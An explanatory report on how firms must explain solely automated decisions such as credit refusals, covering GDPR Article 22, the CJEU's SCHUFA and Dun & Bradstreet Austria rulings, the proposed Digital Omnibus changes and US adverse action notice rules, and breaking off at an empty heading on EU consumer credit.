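# Explaining automated decisions in firms when no human reviews the outcome

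## Automated decisions in firms and what an explanation is for

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person by applying rules or a statistical model to data about them. Firms use such decisions to grant or refuse credit, sort job applications, set insurance prices and suspend drivers from a platform. The deployer is the firm that uses the system, whether it built the system or bought it from a vendor. The affected person is the applicant, candidate or driver whom the decision concerns. A decision is solely automated when no human has a meaningful part in that individual case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have serious effects.

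### A credit card refusal in Berlin

A Berlin bank's software rejected a customer's application for a credit card on its website. The outline of the case is public because he complained and the Berlin data protection authority fined the bank 300,000 euros. Moldova's data protection authority, the NCPDP, described the case in *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a title that wrongly attributes the fine to a federal authority.

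The online form asked for the applicant's income, occupation and personal details, and the bank added data from outside sources. Its software then applied the bank's preset criteria and rules. Lenders commonly build this step as a scorecard, a statistical formula that turns the form, the credit agency's records and any history with the lender into one number. The number estimates how likely the applicant is to fall behind on payments within a set period. The lender sets a cut-off and refuses applicants on the wrong side of it.

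In Berlin, a bank refused an applicant without giving a specific reason. He had a good credit rating and a high regular income, so he doubted the result and asked the bank to explain it. The bank replied with generic information about its scoring process and nothing about his application, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's *Privacy in the Banking Sector* (2023). The Berlin data protection authority (BlnBDI) described this in a 2024 press release as a refusal to give comprehensible information about the reasons.

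A similar case followed in Hamburg. The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report by the city's regulator, records a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company whose software had rejected card applications from several creditworthy customers. The company had not adequately answered their requests for reasons.

### Where a person may stand in the chain

People at the Berlin bank used their judgement to choose the questions on the form, the outside sources and the criteria for rejection, but no one looked at this applicant before the refusal went out. The bank could have had a clerk decide each case with the software's result as advice, or a manager approve a day's results in bulk. It could also have offered human review on request, in which a person re-examines a decision only after the customer objects.

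*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies people's roles in automated decisions by whether the decision would still be made if the person did nothing. The person is a "gate" if it would not, and a "switch" if it would and they can only stop or change it. On an older scale of automation levels, the person is a gate at level five, where the computer acts only once a human approves, and a switch at level six, where it acts unless a human vetoes within a limited time. The two may feel much alike to a busy credit department, but if the computer decides to refuse an application and nobody reads the file, the refusal is held at level five and sent at level six.

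Bulk approval is harder to classify. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, even when it has become routine, yet they class decisions that a firm releases only after a batch review as correction with a delay. By their own test, the classification should depend on whether the batch would go out if the manager never opened it. They also describe people who audit past decisions to improve later ones or set limits in advance, but who don't intervene in individual cases and so can't reverse a refusal that has already been sent to an applicant.

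Whether a decision legally counts as solely automated depends on what the person involved does. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Under the regulator's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a decision is still solely automated if someone only types in the data, but not if someone weighs up the result before applying it. The ICO's example of a solely automated decision is a factory worker's pay for a shift, which follows directly from monitored productivity.

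A decision is still effectively automated if its human reviewer approves results without scrutiny. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EDPS, the data protection supervisor of the EU's own institutions, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for cases where an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. In its example, police officers in Durham, England, had the final say over custody but frequently followed the recommendation of a risk-scoring tool. The EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists what reviewers need to be effective, including an explicit power to override, a cap on the workload for each shift, a plain-language summary of the reasoning in each case, and a log of every override. The EDPS wrote the checklist for public bodies, but none of these items is specific to them.

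This uncertainty about who counts as a reviewer also makes the statistics less reliable. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they made automated decisions in 2024. These figures depend on how firms label their own systems, and many call them "decision support". The ICO infers that humans remain involved in many of these systems, but its own interviews with 30 employers, which ended in January 2026, give reason to doubt this. According to the legal directory Chambers, the ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The 1% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

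### Four jobs of a human reviewer

*Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person inside an automated process. A few, such as slowing the system down or preserving jobs, have little to do with the quality of a particular decision. A reviewer can help the person affected mainly by giving reasons, noticing odd cases, hearing objections and answering for the result.

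Crootof and colleagues point out that reasons let people decide whether to live with a decision or how to fight it. A loan officer who refuses an application can usually tell the applicant why. At the Berlin bank, no person had refused the applicant, so no one could recall the reason, and someone would have had to reconstruct it from the system's rules and records. Involving a human does not guarantee a better explanation. If a loan officer does not understand the output she is passing on, her explanation is "little more than a post hoc rationalization".

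*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) illustrates the second job with a credit system that classes an adult as ineligible because somebody entered the wrong age. A person might catch the mistake from the applicant's photograph. Software will not pass such a case to a human unless its designers have built in a way to do so, and the EDPS lists the belief that it will as a common false assumption about these systems. In the EDPS's example, a well-designed system for welfare claims would alert an official when a claimant's income records conflict with the declared income. Similarly, a bank clerk might have paused before refusing an applicant with a good credit rating and a high income.

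Human review can still leave many errors in place. Michigan's unemployment agency, a state body rather than a firm, ran a system that accused people of benefit fraud and began to seize their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply to a questionnaire. The questionnaires often went to mailboxes that nobody was checking. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93% of the accusations wrong when no human took part and 44% wrong when one did. The difference may not be due to the reviewers, since the two sets of cases may have differed from the start.

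Hearing objections requires someone with the power to change the result. It also requires an applicant who knows that software made the decision and that it can be challenged, a condition that *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) places under transparency. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) argues that an explanation helps the affected person judge whether the reasons were legitimate and challenge them if they were not. It adds that if a human then decides the case afresh and disregards everything the algorithm suggested, an explanation of the first decision may be informative but will have no practical effect on the second. How useful an explanation is to someone who objects therefore depends on the procedure that follows.

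Some of the writers whom Crootof and colleagues survey consider a serious decision by machine an affront in itself, because it reduces a person to a data record. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, has called that view anachronistic. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version of the argument more palatable. It values human decision-makers because they can consider circumstances that a form has no field for and give the person a say.

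*Society-in-the-Loop* argues that a named decision-maker who bears the consequences of mistakes has an incentive to avoid them. Without that person, responsibility passes to the firm and to those inside it who designed, bought or approved the system, which may well be where it belongs. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for a reviewer who can change nothing yet absorbs the blame. Such a reviewer shields the people who were better placed to prevent the error. In both German cases the regulator fined the company, and the Hamburg commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that an organisation whose software decides about people must be able to explain the main reasons for its decisions intelligibly.

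These jobs require different powers, so they can be separated. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the outcome. Someone who gives reasons needs insight into the system but no control over it, and a scapegoat needs only to be present. A firm that removes its reviewers could try to cover each job separately, with a generated letter of reasons, an automatic flag on conflicting data, an appeals desk and a responsible executive. Bringing the reviewers back is not always better. The EDPS advises in its checklist that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be deployed until its designers have fixed it.

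### Who needs an explanation

Complaints about automated decisions tend to fall under transparency, accountability or bias. Transparency is lacking when people do not know how software reached a decision about them, or even that it did. Accountability fails when a mistake comes to light and nobody has to correct it. Bias is the hardest of the three to detect from a single case, because someone has to compare many outcomes to see the pattern, and a rejected job candidate sees only one. A hiring system may reject women more often than men and still make predictions that fit its data, because the data record past discrimination.

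Different readers need different explanations of the same system. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, derives four audiences from European law: data scientists, the system's human operators, affected persons, and a combined group of regulators, judges and auditors. In a firm where no operator reviews individual cases, it makes sense to separate auditors from judges and to add managers and business customers.

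| Audience | What the explanation is for | What would serve after a credit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Accepting, correcting or contesting the result | The facts and criteria behind this refusal |
| Regulator or court | Judging whether the firm kept to the law | The record of the case and the system's documentation |
| Auditor | Finding errors and unequal treatment | Logs of many approvals and refusals |
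| Business customer | Deciding whether and how to rely on the system | Its main factors, approved uses and known weaknesses |
| The firm's managers | Controlling the system and deciding when to stop it | Error rates, complaints and successful appeals |

Business customers are either firms that buy a decision system from a vendor and must answer to their own applicants for what it does, or traders who depend on a platform's software. EU platform rules require platforms to explain the "main parameters" to these traders.

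No single document suits all these readers. CERRE notes that simplifying an explanation leaves out information that some readers may need. But full disclosure can expose trade secrets or help people attack the system.

### Result and system, cause and justification

A local explanation gives the reasons for one result, such as the denial of a loan. A global explanation describes how the system works across all cases. CERRE compares it to the notice that comes with a medicine, which covers the active ingredients, doses and side effects. The Berlin applicant asked for a local explanation and got something closer to a global one.

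Local explanation is easiest with a decision tree, a model made up of a chain of if-then tests. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, gives the example of a refused loan application. The tests cover income, employment history, credit history and loan amount, and anyone with access to the tree can trace the path from those inputs to the refusal. Many current models are too complex to trace this way. For these, firms can use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the result, or counterfactual explanations, which state a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result.

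Even a perfect trace shows only the cause of a decision, meaning what produced it. A justification is an argument that the decision was right by legal or other standards. For the applicant with the mistyped age, the cause of the refusal was a recorded age below the lender's minimum. The lender can easily justify a rule against lending to children, but the refusal was still wrong. A letter defending the rule would have told the applicant nothing useful, whereas one stating the recorded age would have exposed the mistake at once. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation, like the second letter, reports what actually produced the decision. A faithful explanation does not make a decision defensible. A lender could truthfully report that it refused an applicant because of their postcode and still have no good argument for using postcodes.

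Regulators ask for both justifications and causes, and don't always distinguish the two. After the bank was fined, Meike Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, said companies are "obliged to justify" their automated decisions, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But in the NCPDP's account, the bank owed its customer information on the data it had used, the factors in the decision and the criteria for rejection, which are all causes.

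## European data protection law: the text and the rulings

The Berlin bank had to tell its customer why it had refused him because European law attaches extra duties to decisions that software makes alone. A few GDPR articles contain these duties. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has settled much of their meaning only since December 2023.

### From a French law of 1978 to Article 22

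France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The law put a similar limit on administrative and private decisions, including those made by firms. It also gave people the right to know and dispute the reasoning in automated processing when someone used the results against them.

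The EU's Directive 95/46 extended the idea to all member states in 1995. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of them, for example of their creditworthiness or performance at work. Firms could still automate a decision in the course of a contract or where a law allowed it. Another article let people ask for the "logic involved" in such decisions. FPF (2022), a think tank on privacy law, found that the rule on automated decisions was scarcely enforced before the GDPR.

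The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept the rule as Article 22. It added explicit references to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and made consent a further ground for automating decisions. The GDPR binds firms directly, whereas a directive must first be written into each country's law. The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 five years after the GDPR began to apply, in the ruling that Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) discusses.

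### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU listed three conditions that must all hold before Article 22 applies. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract is a legal effect. The usual examples of similarly significant effects, from recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble, are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

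The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a "right", so it applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A bank that automates its refusals without a legal ground therefore breaks the law with the first refusal, even if no applicant complains.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A firm may automate a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A firm may base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law, and only with safeguards in place.

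Firms that rely on a contract or on consent must, under Article 22(3), at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a firm relies on a national law instead, that law must provide the safeguards. The CJEU held that these must include the same rights, as well as sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. The GDPR thus lets firms decide ordinary cases without a human reviewer, provided that they offer human review on request.

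Recital 71 includes an explanation in its list of safeguards. Article 22(3) has nearly the same list but omits the explanation, and lawyers spent years arguing over the difference.

### What a firm must disclose, and when

Articles 13 to 15 set out the duties to inform. These fall on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed, which will usually be the deployer. All three articles require the controller, in the same words, to disclose the existence of automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences for the person.

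Article 13 applies when a firm collects data from the person, as the Berlin bank did with its online form. Article 14 applies when the data comes from elsewhere, such as a credit agency's records. Article 15 gives people a right of access, which they can exercise by asking, including after a refusal. Article 12 requires whatever the firm sends to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

The GDPR imposes these duties "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. If a loan officer has seriously weighed an application, the regulation does not guarantee the applicant an explanation of the logic of the software the officer consulted. Applicants therefore have a firmer claim to an explanation when nobody has read their file. This makes sense if the officer can give reasons herself, but much less if she is passing on a score she doesn't understand. It also gives firms a motive to exaggerate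 how much their reviewers do.

### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016). They read the information duties together with Article 22 and concluded that people would be able to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could ask which factors counted most.

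Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They argued that the right to an explanation appears only in recital 71, and that a recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot create a duty by itself. The omission also looked deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed putting an explanation into the article and the final text left it out.

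Wachter and her colleagues then turned to the information duties. Articles 13 and 14 require a firm to give notice before any decision exists, so the notice can describe only how the system works in general. Article 15 repeats the same phrase, and its word "envisaged" also refers to future consequences. They inferred that a request under Article 15, even one made after a refusal, yields only this global explanation of the system and not a local explanation of the individual decision.

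Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the binding text was enough to establish a right to explanation, whatever the status of the recital. On their reading, the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, usually someone without technical training, and useful, above all for contesting the decision. They also doubted that the system could be separated so neatly from its results. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who really understands how it works and knows the input can work out why it refused a particular applicant.

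The disagreement was mainly about the meaning of Article 15. Wachter and her colleagues read its wording as covering only what a firm could say before making a decision, because the same words appear in Articles 13 and 14. Selbst and Powles argued that the content of a firm's answer should depend on the purpose of the request. The drafting history supported Wachter and her colleagues, but their reading left people with a right to contest decisions whose grounds they might never learn. No court with the authority to settle the question did so until 2025.

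### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

The CJEU first had to decide who must explain a credit refusal when one company calculates the score and another uses it to turn the applicant down. SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders and other partners with information on people's creditworthiness. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as that group did.

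A lender turned down a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

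The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges found the concept broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The calculation was profiling. The score had a significant effect because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

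The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to disclose its logic, and the lender generally could not disclose it because it never had the information. The ruling treats the score itself as a decision, so the duty to disclose falls on the company that knows how the score was calculated.

A credit agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions to produce scores. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law supplied one, since the relevant provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

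The ruling gives less guidance on lenders who treat a score as one consideration among several. "Almost all cases" was a finding about the practice in this dispute, and the CJEU did not say how much less a lender must rely on a score before it stops being a decision. There is also a practical difficulty, because OQ can demand human intervention from SCHUFA, but an employee there could only correct a wrong score, not grant her the loan.

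### When human involvement is more than a token

Within a single firm, an employee's part in the process may take the decision out of Article 22. The main guidance on this dates from October 2017. It comes from the Article 29 Working Party, in which the national regulators worked together until the European Data Protection Board replaced it. The guidelines, which the Board later endorsed, require the employee's involvement to be meaningful, which rules out rubber-stamping, as Rijo notes.

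Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who is allowed to override the software but sees only its score cannot consider all the relevant data.

This approach depends on what the reviewer does, whereas the CJEU in SCHUFA considered how often the outcome followed the score, so the two can give different results. Suppose a bank's credit officers read every file carefully and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because they find the score reliable. The bank's own decisions would arguably not be solely automated, but the agency's score could still play the determining role that makes the score itself a decision. The applicant would then have to ask the agency for the logic behind the score. A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence of how carefully officers review files, since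 they may agree with the score because it is accurate or because they don't check it.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act address human oversight but say too little about its quality. It calls for firms to assess continuously whether human control works, and warns that oversight without such checks may make matters worse for the people affected. This criticism is fair, because the guidelines describe a competent reviewer, which does not show that anyone's review changes a wrong result.

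### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of the dispute over explanations. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract worth 10 euros a month with a customer known as CK. According to the ruling, the operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which found her not creditworthy enough.

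CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from what D&B had told her how it had arrived at her score.

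That judgment became final, but D&B sent her nothing further. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city declined, saying D&B had already done enough. She then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, where it emerged that the information D&B had given her, including a score, showed her to have very good credit standing. Yet the profiling behind the refusal had apparently rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. If so, the calculation D&B had explained could not have led to the refusal.

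The Vienna court appointed an expert to set out the minimum D&B would have to disclose. The expert drew up a demanding list, with a further item meant to let CK verify the rest. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. The CJEU's reasoning is relevant to most of the list, though the judgment does not go through it item by item.

| What the expert wanted D&B to disclose | Where the CJEU's judgment leaves it |
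|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | CK must be able to understand which of her data D&B used; the general right of access covers the data themselves |
| The mathematical formula behind the score | The formula alone is not an explanation, and the full algorithm is not necessarily required |
| The value CK received for each factor | No specific ruling |
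| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | No specific ruling, though a statement of what would have changed the result may convey part of this |
| A list of scores from the six months before and after hers, produced by the same rule | An authority or court must decide how much she may see if the list contains other people's protected data |

### What the explanation must contain

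The CJEU started with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies across the EU's official languages. The Dutch version suggests useful information, the Romanian relevant information, and the English and German can also mean information that is easy to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation must satisfy all of them. To interpret "logic", they drew on the Czech and Polish versions, which refer to procedure and principles.

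The court then stated, in paragraphs 55 and 56 of the judgment, that the main purpose of a request under Article 15(1)(h) is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3). Someone who doesn't know the reasons for a decision cannot effectively give a view on it or contest it. Selbst and Powles had made essentially the same argument eight years earlier.

Paragraph 57 goes further and recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result for the individual. The CJEU found this right in Article 15, which it interpreted using recital 71, and held that it extends beyond a general description of the system. Sceptics had been right that Article 22(3) contains no such right.

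The firm has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a clear and plausible account that is untrue does not comply. At paragraph 59, the judges ruled that a firm cannot answer a request with just a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining, so a lender that chose a model it cannot explain still owes the applicant an explanation. The judges did not say what should happen if no faithful and intelligible explanation can be found.

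At paragraph 62 the CJEU suggested that, for profiling, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. As an invented example, D&B might tell her that she would have passed with the same details and a different address. This is the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It would give CK something specific to contest, the use of her address.

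The judges offered the method as one possibility and left the assessment to the national court. They did not say how many variations a firm must report or who should choose them, so a firm could pick a true statement that is of little use. Telling CK that she would have passed had she been twenty years older would show her that age mattered, but not whether a wrong address had also counted against her.

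The CJEU also addressed the contradiction between the favourable score and the refusal. If D&B had failed to give CK the profile it produced for the operator, she could obtain it through her right of access. At paragraph 65, the judges added that if the Vienna court confirms a difference between the two results, that difference must also be explained. D&B must set out how it reached the result that led to the refusal, and a firm cannot meet its duty by explaining a different calculation.

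### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and D&B had both invoked trade secrets. Austrian law supported this defence because, as a rule, it denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. A scoring formula can easily meet the EU definition of a trade secret, which is information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret.

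Recital 63 of the GDPR protects trade secrets against the right of access but adds that this protection should not result in a refusal to provide any information. The CJEU set out a procedure for applying this principle in paragraphs 74 to 76 of its ruling. A firm that considers the information protected must submit it to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the firm must disclose to the applicant.

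The firm therefore no longer makes the final decision on whether to disclose its secret. A blanket exclusion like Austria's is incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state may not decide in advance the result of weighing the competing interests. The procedure also addresses part of the firm's concern, since an authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy and a court can restrict access to its files. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list.

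In many cases the conflict may be smaller than firms suggest. An applicant seldom needs the formula, and under paragraph 59 the formula alone would not satisfy the duty. Telling her that a recent move lowered her score reveals very little to a competitor. A real conflict is more likely when a firm must prove that its explanation is true, because the proof may require disclosing the weights, the thresholds and other customers' scores.

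### Who checks that the explanation is true

The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can verify that the decision was based on it. It feared that without such a check, any firm could provide false information and the right would be worthless. The expert had included the list of comparison scores to make this check possible.

The CJEU answered only part of the question, noting at paragraph 63 that people can check the accuracy of their personal data through the general right of access. But a firm can hold correct data and still give a false account of how it used them. CK could confirm that her date of birth and address were correct without knowing whether D&B had weighted them equally. The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" makes a false account unlawful, but it doesn't give the applicant a way to detect one.

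The GDPR provides some of the tools. A firm must be able to show that it complies with the data protection principles, authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and a court can appoint an expert, as the one in Vienna did. But under the ruling, the trade-secret procedure brings in an authority or court only when a firm objects to disclosure. If a firm sends a plausible letter and claims no secret, nobody outside the firm has to look at the model unless the applicant becomes suspicious and complains.

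CK had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because she was refused despite a very good score. Most false explanations will not contradict the result so obviously. Even so, she was still waiting when the CJEU ruled, more than five years after the final Austrian judgment in her favour. Cases can move faster now that the law is clearer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

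The judgment also leaves open what an applicant can do with a truthful explanation that reveals a poor reason. It requires D&B to state the principles it applied, but not to defend them. CK could use the explanation to contest the refusal, but Article 22(3) sets no standard for how the person reviewing it must judge her objection.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The amendment would replace people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when firms may take them. The three grounds for such decisions would remain, but a solely automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could take it.

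The change to the contract ground would matter most to firms. Under the 2017 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" if the firm has other effective and less intrusive means to reach the same goal. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may well meet the necessity test. A small lender with capable credit officers would find it harder. Under the Commission's wording, the lender would not have to show why its officers could not make the decisions.

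EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal turns a prohibition into a permission with conditions. It also expected automation to become the default in employment, credit and access to services. The first objection seems weaker, because the Commission's text allows automated decisions "only" on the listed grounds and so still forbids the rest. The objection to the contract ground is stronger, because most of the decisions in question precede or accompany a contract, and a lender would no longer need to compare its software with a human alternative.

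Member states objected to the form of the Commission's proposed change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, because it appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A later draft from the Council's presidency, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, restored the opening words about a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It also kept human intervention, the right to express a view and the right to contest. Yet the draft kept much of the substance of the Commission's proposal, since its recital 38 still provided that a firm may automate a decision that a human could also take.

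Another amendment could affect explanations more directly. The Commission proposed letting firms refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender might try this argument against a rejected applicant who wants the logic behind the decision in order to win a loan, although the CJEU regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of such a request. The Council of the EU's May draft instead required the firm to show that the person intended to abuse the right. One of its examples is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Under the draft, firms would also still have to give notice of automated decisions in the simple, low-risk customer relationships covered by a new exemption.

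The May text was a working draft, and the governments went on negotiating for five months. On 7 October 2026 their ambassadors failed to agree, and on 21 October they adopted a 179-page negotiating mandate, as Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), which cites the news site netzpolitik.org. KIberblick adds that the mandate would make it easier for firms to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests.

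Talks between the Council and the European Parliament can start only once the Parliament has a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In June, a joint draft report from two of its committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). KIberblick expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Until the new law takes effect, firms remain bound by the current Article 22 and the CJEU's reading of it.

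## Other laws: where the absence of a human changes the duty

Under the GDPR, an applicant loses the guaranteed right to an explanation of the software if a loan officer seriously considers the application. A US lender, however, must give a refused applicant its reasons whether an officer or a program made the decision, and several newer laws in Europe, Australia and Colorado apply whenever software contributes to a result. In the UK and California, the main duties still depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision.

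### Credit refusals in the United States

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and in 1976 added a duty to give reasons. Legislators expected the duty to deter discrimination, because a lender that must state its reasons finds it harder to act on a forbidden one. They also wanted refused applicants to learn where their credit records were weak. Both aims apply equally to decisions made by loan officers and by computers, and the duty does not depend on whether a decision is automated.

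Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must send an adverse action notice, which either states the main reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific. A lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so the Berlin bank's generic reply to its customer would not have met this requirement.

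According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The CJEU set much the same requirement of faithfulness decades later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A lender must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repayment, such as the age of the car she wants to finance. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her, according to the commentary. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time or how much longer would have been enough.

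Human involvement affects which reasons a lender must give for a refusal. If an officer decided, the reasons must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. If a scoring system decided, they must relate to the factors it scored. Many lenders use both, and when they do, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If she passes the score but an officer then refuses her, the lender must give the officer's reasons, even if the score used some of the same facts. If her score falls in a grey band, neither a pass nor a fail, and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages.

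### Two ways to choose the reasons

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Almost every refused applicant could have scored higher on several factors, so the lender needs a method for deciding which were the main reasons. The commentary describes two methods. In both, the lender subtracts the applicant's points on each factor from the average for that factor and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. A lender may use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

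The choice can change the letter. Suppose a lender's pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 180.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 70 | 10 | 95 | 35 |
| Card balances | 40 | 45 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| Recent applications | 50 | 40 | none | 45 | none |
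| Total | 180 | 205 | | 245 | |

Her main weakness is a short credit history, followed by her payment record, if the lender compares her with applicants who barely passed. If it compares her with everyone who applied, her main weakness is her payment record, followed by her card balances. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore lawfully send her different letters, both accurate. The comparison with applicants who barely passed seems more useful to someone who wants to know what separated her from approval, while the comparison with all applicants tells her more about how her record looks in general.

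Both methods rely on each factor earning its own points. In a more complex model, the effect of a short credit history may depend on income, debts and hundreds of other inputs, so there are no separate points to compare. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator that writes Regulation B, said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them, and that not understanding its own algorithm is no defence. It also warned that a lender using approximate explanation methods must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible with some models.

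Lenders had been ticking the nearest reason on the sample form that comes with the regulation. In a second circular, issued in September 2023, the CFPB told them that the form's list is only illustrative and that they must state the real reason even if it isn't listed. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may need to name the type of business or goods that counted against her.

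The circulars were policy statements and created no duties. In May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue guidance only sparingly. Lenders can no longer rely on the circulars to predict what the CFPB will enforce. The withdrawal did not change the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from the act and Regulation B.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a refused applicant a right to reasons but no right to have a person reconsider her case. She can dispute errors in a credit agency's file under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but the lender does not have to decide again if the file is corrected. The right to reasons is specific to credit. A rejected job candidate has no general federal equivalent, and New York City's law on hiring software covers audits and notices, not the grounds for rejecting an individual.

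### Consumer credit in the EU

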